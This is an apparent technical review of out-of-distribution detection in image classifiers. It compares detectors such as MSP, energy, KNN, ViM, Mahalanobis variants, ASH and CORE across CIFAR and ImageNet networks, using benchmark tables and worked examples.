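Neural collapse is a pattern that appears in classifiers late in training, when the features of each class cluster more and more tightly around their mean. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) gives a formal definition, in which the within-class covariance $\Sigma$ shrinks towards zero and the class means, measured from the overall mean, move towards equal lengths and equal angles from one another. With ten classes, that angle is about 96 degrees. The weight vectors of the last layer also line up with the class means, so choosing the highest logit becomes the same as choosing the nearest mean.

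The three-dimensional example is partly collapsed, because the training features of each class don't vary in the first two directions. The table leaves out Mahalanobis distance because computing it for this example would require dividing by a variance of zero.

The 2023 paper uses collapse to explain why distances work. If ID features form tight clusters, a picture whose features fall outside them stands out. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes the resulting detector as measuring how well a feature vector lines up with the weight vector of its predicted class, then adding a term for the feature vector's length.

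OOD features can fall inside ID clusters even when those clusters are tight. A network that maps all cats to one point may map dogs to the same point. Collapse also removes variation that doesn't help to separate the classes, some of which might have distinguished an OOD picture from an ID one. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) tested this by training with CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls each picture's features towards the centre of its class. This made the clusters tighter but OOD detection worse.

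Researchers even disagree about what earlier evidence shows. *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites Haas and colleagues as finding that nearly collapsed features harm detection and that scaling features to length one partly repairs the damage. *Don't Collapse Your Features* cites what appears to be the same work as finding that this scaling makes features collapse early and improves detection. Scaling helps in both accounts, so it may help for reasons unrelated to collapse, such as removing differences in feature length.

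Collapse is incomplete in practice. *CORE* found that the part of the features outside the predicted class's weight direction still pointed in a direction typical of each class, in all five combinations of network and dataset tested. Under full collapse, the class means would line up with the weights and this remainder would vanish, so *CORE* depends on information that collapse has not yet erased. Some clustering helps a distance-based detector, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that more always helps.

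### Feature length

With no bias, each logit is a product of two lengths and the cosine of an angle:

$$l_i = \lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos\theta_i.$$

Doubling the length of a feature vector doubles all its logits, so output-based scores depend on both length and direction. KNN uses only direction, so it misses R in the example, which has an ordinary direction but an unusual length.

According to *BootOOD* (2025), neural collapse makes feature lengths similar across classes, so a picture with an unusual feature length should stand out. *BootOOD* also criticizes detectors that rely on ID and OOD features pointing in clearly different directions. When OOD pictures look like ID ones, their features may not differ clearly in direction.

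Measurements differ on whether ID or OOD pictures have longer feature vectors. Sun and colleagues found longer vectors for ID pictures in their contrastive network, but in the ImageNet networks of Müller and Hein, natural OOD pictures often had the longer ones. In those ImageNet networks, the extra length would raise the energy scores of pictures that a detector should reject.

On CIFAR-10, the length of the feature vector doesn't seem to be the most useful information. KNN discards it and still has a higher AUROC than energy on every OpenOOD set except MNIST, where the two are about equal. But KNN also uses feature directions that don't affect the logits, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

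### Unusual or uncertain does not mean OOD

Li and colleagues argue that both families measure the wrong thing. In their view, output-based scores measure only doubt about which ID label fits, and representation-based scores measure whether a picture's features are unusual, which is not the same as whether it comes from a different distribution. A network can learn to tell cars from trucks without learning what distinguishes a dog from both, so a picture of a dog may produce ordinary features or a confident answer.

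In one test, LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, was trained on CIFAR-10 automobiles and trucks. It labelled dogs as trucks with almost the same range of confidence as real trucks. Output-based detectors can also mistake ID pictures for OOD ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so their labels are ambiguous and the network's confidence can be low, although the photographs are clearly ID. When Li and colleagues used output-based scores to separate these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes, the AUROC was only about 60%.

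For representation-based scores, they tried to separate two causes of error in four ImageNet networks:

- **Features that overlap.** They trained a linear classifier on examples of both ID and OOD features. Even with this help, it could not fully separate the two on the harder sets, and they treat its remaining error as impossible for any feature-based detector to remove.
- **Features that don't help.** They looked at the OOD pictures to choose how many principal directions Mahalanobis distance should use. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, so the directions left out had been hiding useful information.

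A real detector couldn't choose directions this way, because the best ones depend on the OOD pictures. The 32 directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs.

The first estimate is less absolute than Li and colleagues suggest, because their classifier was linear and its remaining error is not a limit for every detector. Suppose the OOD pictures in the three-dimensional example lay at (8, 1, ±6) and (1, 8, ±6). They would lie on both sides of the training features, so no linear score could exceed an AUROC of 50%, while the distance to the nearest neighbour would separate them perfectly.

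Li and colleagues also tested several possible remedies:

- **Combining the families.** Adding Mahalanobis distance to MSP helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM didn't consistently beat its simpler rivals either.
- **Larger models.** Even a very large vision transformer, pretrained on data from the internet, left more than 5% error from overlapping features on ImageNet-OOD.
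- **An extra "OOD" class.** They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of OOD. It then detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters or mice.
- **Training on outliers.** On CIFAR-10, this improved detection for most OOD sets but not for MNIST. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on ID classes shown in a changed form, such as blurred or noisy pictures.

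The argument proves that neither family can offer a guarantee. The scores can still be useful, because unusual features can be good evidence that a picture is OOD, even though having them is not the same as being OOD. On the OpenOOD test, KNN ranks about 91% of near-OOD pairs correctly. The clearest failures come from networks with two or three classes, which need to learn very little about the world. Li and colleagues themselves recommend pretraining on many classes.

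In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) responds to this argument and largely accepts it. The paper measures how a transformer's features change when parts of the network are switched off. In 19 settings, a linear classifier trained on these measurements, with OOD examples included, detected OOD inputs with an AUROC of 87% to 100%. No detector fitted to ID data alone matched it. The measurements therefore contained the information needed to detect OOD inputs, but finding it required OOD examples.

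Balachandran adds that some apparent failures come from faulty tests. In one test on scanned documents, a detector scored 32.6%, far worse than guessing, because the supposed OOD class had been part of the training data. After Balachandran removed that class and retrained the network, the score rose to 91.1%. Such faults don't explain detectors' failures on the usual image benchmarks, though. A check of 24 standard dataset pairs flagged only one, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as OOD, which Balachandran considers hard rather than faulty.

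The gap between ordinary detectors and those fitted using OOD examples may also exaggerate the room for improvement. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted linear detectors to features using OOD pictures. They tested each detector either on new pictures from the same OOD dataset or on a dataset not used to fit it. For comparison, they used a score based on Mahalanobis distances that needs no OOD pictures. The table gives average AUROC.

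| Training set | Fitted, same OOD dataset | Fitted, unseen OOD dataset | No OOD pictures used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 94.51 | 74.70 | 80.84 |
| ImageNet | 98.91 | 91.65 | 89.13 |

Most of the apparent gain came from learning to recognise a particular OOD dataset. This supports Li and colleagues' claim that the useful directions differ from one OOD dataset to another, but it makes their linear classifier a poor measure of what a better detector could achieve on unknown pictures. With CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse on an unseen dataset than the score that used no OOD pictures. With ImageNet, it did 2.5 points better, so different kinds of OOD pictures seem to share some directions.

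## Whether the CIFAR-10 ranking holds for other datasets and networks

When the training set has more classes than CIFAR-10, KNN and ViM keep their lead over MSP on far-OOD images but lose it on near-OOD ones. Zhang and colleagues ran the same detectors on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. All figures are AUROC. The ImageNet-1K figures come from a single ResNet-50, and the others are means over three ResNet-18s, except KNN's near-OOD figure for CIFAR-100. That figure is the average of two results from *CORE*, which tested one of OpenOOD's trained networks.

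| Detector | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.27 | 77.76 | 83.34 | 90.13 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 80.91 | 79.77 | 82.50 | 90.86 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.69 | 69.39 | 61.93 | 74.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 80.15 | 82.92 | 82.57 | 88.06 | 76.99 | 86.38 |
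| KNN | 79.2 | 82.40 | 81.57 | 93.16 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ViM | 74.98 | 81.70 | 78.68 | 91.26 | 72.08 | 92.68 |

For CIFAR-100, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. For both ImageNet versions, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard (49,000 pictures from 980 other categories of the larger ImageNet-21K collection) and NINCO (5,879 hand-checked pictures), and the far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet sets by how poorly detectors performed on them, which partly explains the lower scores on the near-OOD sets.

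On near-OOD images, ViM trails MSP by 4 to 5 points on all three training sets. KNN is about level with MSP on CIFAR-100 but trails it by 4.9 points on ImageNet-1K. KNN led on CIFAR-10, but energy, MSP and relative Mahalanobis each rank first on one of these three sets.

As on CIFAR-10, MSP and energy stay within a point of each other on near-OOD images, and plain Mahalanobis distance is last in every column. Here, its near-OOD scores are not far above chance, and the relative version adds 21 to 22 points, compared with 5.6 on CIFAR-10. These results fit Ren and colleagues' explanation that many uninformative directions outweigh a few useful ones.

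Distance-based scores also remain strong on textures. Sun and colleagues tested KNN and energy on an ordinarily trained ImageNet ResNet-50, with thresholds that accepted 95% of ID pictures. KNN accepted 10.9% of texture pictures, while energy accepted 53.7%. But KNN accepted more OOD pictures than energy on the other three sets, including Places, where it accepted 78.2% of scenes and energy accepted 64.9%. KNN's better average FPR95 (54.7% against 58.4%) therefore depends on the textures, and its average AUROC was lower than energy's.

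### What more classes do to distances

CORE's results for each OOD set show where KNN and ViM gain and lose on CIFAR-100. The table compares their leads over MSP, in AUROC points, with those in the CIFAR-10 results.

| OOD pictures | KNN, CIFAR-10 | KNN, CIFAR-100 | ViM, CIFAR-10 | ViM, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR dataset | +2.5 | −1.6 | +0.6 | −6.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | +2.7 | +1.3 | +0.8 | −3.7 |
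| Places365 | +2.9 | 0.0 | +0.6 | −3.3 |
| MNIST | +1.6 | +5.0 | +2.1 | +7.9 |
| SVHN | +1.2 | +5.5 | +3.0 | +4.5 |
| Textures | +3.3 | +6.5 | +5.3 | +8.1 |

With CIFAR-100, the leads over MSP grew on digits, house numbers and textures but shrank or became deficits on objects and scenes. ViM was only slightly ahead of MSP on the three object and scene sets even with CIFAR-10, so CIFAR-100 widened an existing difference between the two groups of datasets.

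One likely reason is that classes crowd together as their number grows. Suppose a network has only two features, scaled to length one, so that every picture lies on a circle, and the classes are evenly spaced around it. A picture halfway between two neighbouring classes is 18 degrees from each class centre when there are ten classes, but only 1.8 degrees when there are 100. If the pictures of a class scatter by about 3 degrees around its centre, the halfway picture stands out with ten classes but not with 100.

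In a real network with 512 feature dimensions, 100 class means can all lie about 90.6 degrees apart, only slightly closer than the 96.4 degrees possible for ten. The classes therefore don't have to be crowded, but they will be if the network places similar objects near one another. An unknown animal is then more likely to land near a known class when the training set contains many animal classes, while a house number resembles none of the classes, however many there are.

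The logits also lose less of the information in the features when there are more classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, at least 502 of the 512 feature directions have no effect on the logits. The figure is at least 412 for CIFAR-100, and at least 1,048 of 2,048 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, has 768 features and a thousand ImageNet logits, so its logits can determine the features completely. MSP and energy still reduce those logits to one number, but the case for using the features directly is weaker for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

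In *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024), Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund trained networks on the same CIFAR-100 pictures with either 100 labels or 20 broader ones, which makes it possible to separate the effect of finer labels from that of more varied pictures. For each detector, they report the best AUROC any of their networks reached, taking the median over seven OOD sets.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 pictures, 20 labels | CIFAR-100 pictures, 100 labels |
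|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.3 | 80.5 | 79.9 |
| Energy | 91.3 | 82.7 | 81.4 |
| KNN | 93.6 | 84.2 | 83.3 |
| ViM | 95.7 | 84.3 | 81.4 |

With 20 labels, all four detectors scored 9 to 11 points lower than on CIFAR-10. Increasing the number of labels to 100 lowered scores by at most 3 more points, with ViM losing the most. The variety of the pictures therefore seems to matter more than how finely the labels divide them. But most of the seven OOD sets differ strongly from the training data, so finer labels could do more harm on near-OOD pictures.

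### Misclassified pictures and wrong labels

Classifiers also make more mistakes when there are more classes. Accuracy in OpenOOD is 95.1% on CIFAR-10 but 77.3% on CIFAR-100 and 76.2% on ImageNet-1K. If a classifier's accuracy is $a$, a detector's AUROC splits into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC} = a\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}.$$

The first part compares OOD images with ID images the classifier labels correctly, and the second compares them with ID images it labels wrongly.

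Across 396 classifiers, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found a median $\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$ of about 50% for MSP, which means MSP often can't tell a misclassified ID picture from an OOD one. Four of the 20 detectors, including ViM and plain Mahalanobis distance, had a median of at least 60%. None of the others had a median above 55%.

If MSP's AUROC for separating misclassified pictures from OOD ones is also 50% on OpenOOD's networks, misclassified pictures explain most of MSP's decline on CIFAR-100. Its near-OOD AUROC falls from 88.0% on CIFAR-10 to 80.3% on CIFAR-100, but solving the equation for correctly classified pictures gives 90.0% on CIFAR-10 and 89.2% on CIFAR-100. ViM's fall below MSP must have another cause, because ViM is better than MSP at separating misclassified pictures from OOD ones.

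The 396 classifiers differed in design and in the quality of their training labels. The designs were ResNet-18, a transformer and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention. Some label sets were clean, some contained real mistakes by crowd workers, and others contained artificial errors. The median AUROC over all detectors and networks fell by more than 5 points when only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong.

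Feature-based scores still outperformed output-based ones with crowd-sourced CIFAR-10 labels, 40% of which were wrong. The best AUROC was 86.7% for Mahalanobis distance, 86.3% for both KNN and ViM, 83.0% for energy and 82.5% for MSP. These figures use the best network for each detector, which favours detectors whose results vary widely between networks, such as Mahalanobis distance. Its first place is therefore less informative than the gap between feature-based and output-based scores.

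### ReAct and ASH

Activation shaping changes the features before the last layer turns them into logits. ReAct caps every activation at an upper limit. Suppose a logit is the sum of four features, an ID picture has features (3, 3, 3, 3) and an OOD picture has (1, 1, 1, 10). The logits are 12 and 13, so the OOD picture looks more familiar. With a cap of 4, they become 12 and 7. ASH instead sets a fixed percentage of the activations to zero, starting with the smallest. Both methods then usually compute the energy score.

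On ImageNet-1K, ASH has the highest AUROC of the post-hoc detectors in OpenOOD, with 78.17% on near-OOD and 95.74% on far-OOD images. ReAct reaches 77.38% and 93.67%. On CIFAR-10, ASH drops to 75.27% on near-OOD images, almost 13 points below MSP. Small image size can't fully explain this drop, because CIFAR-100 images are just as small and ASH is slightly better than energy there on far-OOD images (80.58% against 79.77%).

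ASH also fails on transformers. In CORE's tests on ImageNet, ASH's average AUROC was 83.7% on a ResNet-50 but 36.8% on ViT-B/16. CORE attributes the difference to how the networks produce their features. A ResNet's last activations are mostly small, with a few large ones, so removing the small ones mainly removes noise. Transformers normalise their features, which spreads the information more evenly.

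Zhang and colleagues found that ReAct did much worse on transformers, but it beat energy on both transformers that CORE tested.

### Small changes to a CIFAR-10 network

The ranking can change even when the training set is still CIFAR-10. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) compared three variants of deep ResNets (ResNet-101 and ResNet-110). The table gives detection accuracy, the share of correct decisions at the best threshold.

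| OOD pictures | Variant | Classifier accuracy | KNN | Mahalanobis | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | first | 94.50 | 86.05 | 83.40 | 83.69 | 82.64 |
| SVHN | second | 93.64 | 87.14 | 82.07 | 79.73 | 74.41 |
| SVHN | third | 92.91 | 82.84 | 83.30 | 72.27 | 66.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | first | 94.50 | 79.38 | 77.98 | 81.33 | 81.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | second | 93.64 | 81.39 | 80.68 | 80.12 | 80.17 |
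| CIFAR-100 | third | 92.91 | 79.75 | 78.19 | 79.14 | 77.80 |

Classifier accuracy varies by only 1.6 points, but energy's detection accuracy on SVHN varies by 16 points. KNN beats MSP and energy in every row but one of the six, a near-OOD test on the most accurate network.

Other experiments in the same paper are much less favourable to KNN. When Szyc and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 ResNet with different random seeds, KNN's area under the precision-recall curve on SVHN averaged 74.5%, with a standard deviation of 13.3 points. MSP averaged 83.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, energy scored highest in every run, averaging 87.1% against 62.3% for KNN.

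This contradicts OpenOOD, where KNN leads on CIFAR-100 and hardly varies between runs. Data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures) may explain some of the difference. On CIFAR-100, KNN's detection accuracy was 81.3% after training with geometric distortions such as shifts and rotations, but only 58.3% after training with blanked-out patches. MSP scored 82.6% and 77.4% in the same tests, and it beat KNN under all six augmentation settings. The choice of OOD pictures doesn't explain the difference, since drawing different random samples of them barely changed the ranking.

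KNN's near-OOD lead on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on the training recipe. Comparing detectors on only one trained network is particularly risky for KNN and energy, because their scores changed far more than MSP's in some of these tests.

### Forty-four ImageNet networks

Müller and Hein compared detectors on 44 ImageNet networks, including ResNets, newer convolutional networks and many transformers. They used the same five OOD sets as OpenOOD's ImageNet test and set each threshold to accept 95% of ID pictures. The average share of OOD pictures accepted was:

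| Detector | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Energy | 53.0 |
| MSP | 52.7 |
| KNN | 48.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 |
| ViM | 41.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9 |

Feature-based scores do best here, as they do on CIFAR-10, and energy again does no better than MSP. But plain Mahalanobis distance, the worst of the six in OpenOOD, now beats MSP by 10 points. Mahalanobis++, which first scales the features to length one, was the best method on 30 of the 44 networks. Scaling lowered the average FPR95 by 7.6 points over all five sets and by 10.9 points on NINCO. Contamination doesn't account for the gain, because NINCO has no pictures containing ID objects, whereas *In or Out?* found them in more than half the pictures in some ImageNet test sets.

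The averages hide large differences between individual networks. Those with "21K" in the table learned from ImageNet-21K before ImageNet-1K.

| Network | MSP | Energy | KNN | ViM | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.0 | 95.9 | 67.8 | 53.1 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 54.0 | 47.3 | 47.0 | 72.0 | 95.5 | 44.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 61.4 | 90.9 | 58.7 | 52.8 | 54.2 | 44.6 |
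| ConvNeXt-B, 21K | 41.7 | 40.1 | 37.2 | 29.5 | 33.6 | 24.3 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg, 21K | 46.5 | 33.7 | 54.3 | 26.9 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| SwinV2-B, 21K | 43.4 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 26.7 |

The two ResNet-50s have the same design, yet plain Mahalanobis distance is the best of these detectors on one and almost useless on the other. The first ResNet-50 is more accurate than the one in OpenOOD (80.9% against 76.2%), so its training must have differed. ReAct, which did well in OpenOOD, accepted 99.4% of the OOD pictures on the first ResNet-50. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) studied such training effects by testing 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet ResNet-50s.

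Pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered energy's FPR95 on ConvNeXt-B from 90.9% to 40.1%. Some of this improvement may not carry over to objects outside ImageNet-21K. SSB-hard takes its images from ImageNet-21K categories, so a pretrained network may already have learned to recognise the objects that the detector is supposed to flag as out-of-distribution.

### CORE and the failure of KNN on a vision transformer

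CORE is meant to avoid such swings between networks. It adds the energy score to a score for the part of the features that doesn't affect the predicted class's logit. The table shows average AUROC over eight OOD sets for each network.

| Detector | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.2 | 74.4 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 85.0 |
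| Energy | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 |
| KNN | 81.5 | 80.8 | 73.0 | 44.8 | 83.6 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 81.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.3 |
| ViM | 80.3 | 78.5 | 82.4 | 77.4 | 89.6 |
| CORE | 82.1 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 90.7 |

CORE has the highest average over the five networks, at 84.9%, followed by Mahalanobis++ at 83.6%. CORE combines energy with a remainder score and beats both on every network. The remainder score alone beats energy on all three ImageNet networks but loses to it on both CIFAR-100 networks. CORE still does poorly when the OOD images resemble the training images. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, it scored 77.4%, below plain MSP at 78.7%. None of these tests used CIFAR-10 as the training set.

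KNN's 44.8% on ViT-B/16 is worse than guessing and seems to conflict with the results of Sun and colleagues. They also tested a ViT-B/16, and KNN's average FPR95 was 38.0%, much better than the 63.2% for Mahalanobis distance. The choice of OOD pictures can't explain the conflict, because both studies used iNaturalist, and KNN's FPR95 on it was 7.3% for Sun and colleagues and 98.0% in CORE's test. The trained networks may have differed, but this is unlikely to explain the conflict either. Müller and Hein tested six ViT-B/16 networks, and KNN's average FPR95 ranged from 35.6% to 65.5%.

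The number of stored training images made a much bigger difference. CORE's main ImageNet tests gave KNN only 1% of the training set, about 13 images per class. With the full set, KNN's AUROC on the same transformer was 77.8%. CORE attributes KNN's poor results to hubness, the tendency of a few points to be near neighbours of many others, but that alone doesn't explain why the full set works so much better.

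A value of $k$ too large for the store could explain it. Suppose the classes form tight clusters at right angles to one another, with 13 stored pictures each, and an OOD picture lies halfway between two of them. With $k = 10$, the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour is close to 0 for an ID picture and 0.77 for the OOD picture. With $k = 20$, the ID picture's distance jumps to 1.41, because its own class has only 13 stored pictures and the 20th neighbour comes from another class. The OOD picture has 26 stored pictures at 0.77, so its distance stays the same and it looks more familiar than the ID picture.

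Sun and colleagues avoided this problem on a ResNet-50 by lowering $k$ from 1,000 to 10 when they kept only 1% of the pictures, and detection hardly changed. CORE doesn't state its $k$. If it was 1,000 throughout, only the full set, with about 1,280 pictures per class, had enough. That would fit the transformer's AUROC of 44.8% with 1% of the pictures, 37.0% with 10% and 77.8% with all of them. It fits Swin-B less well, where KNN scored 83.6% with 1%, 71.4% with 10% and 85.9% with the full set.

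With the full store, KNN is close to MSP on all three ImageNet networks. It scores 79.5% against MSP's 78.8% on ResNet-50, 77.8% against 79.9% on ViT-B/16 and 85.9% against 85.0% on Swin-B.
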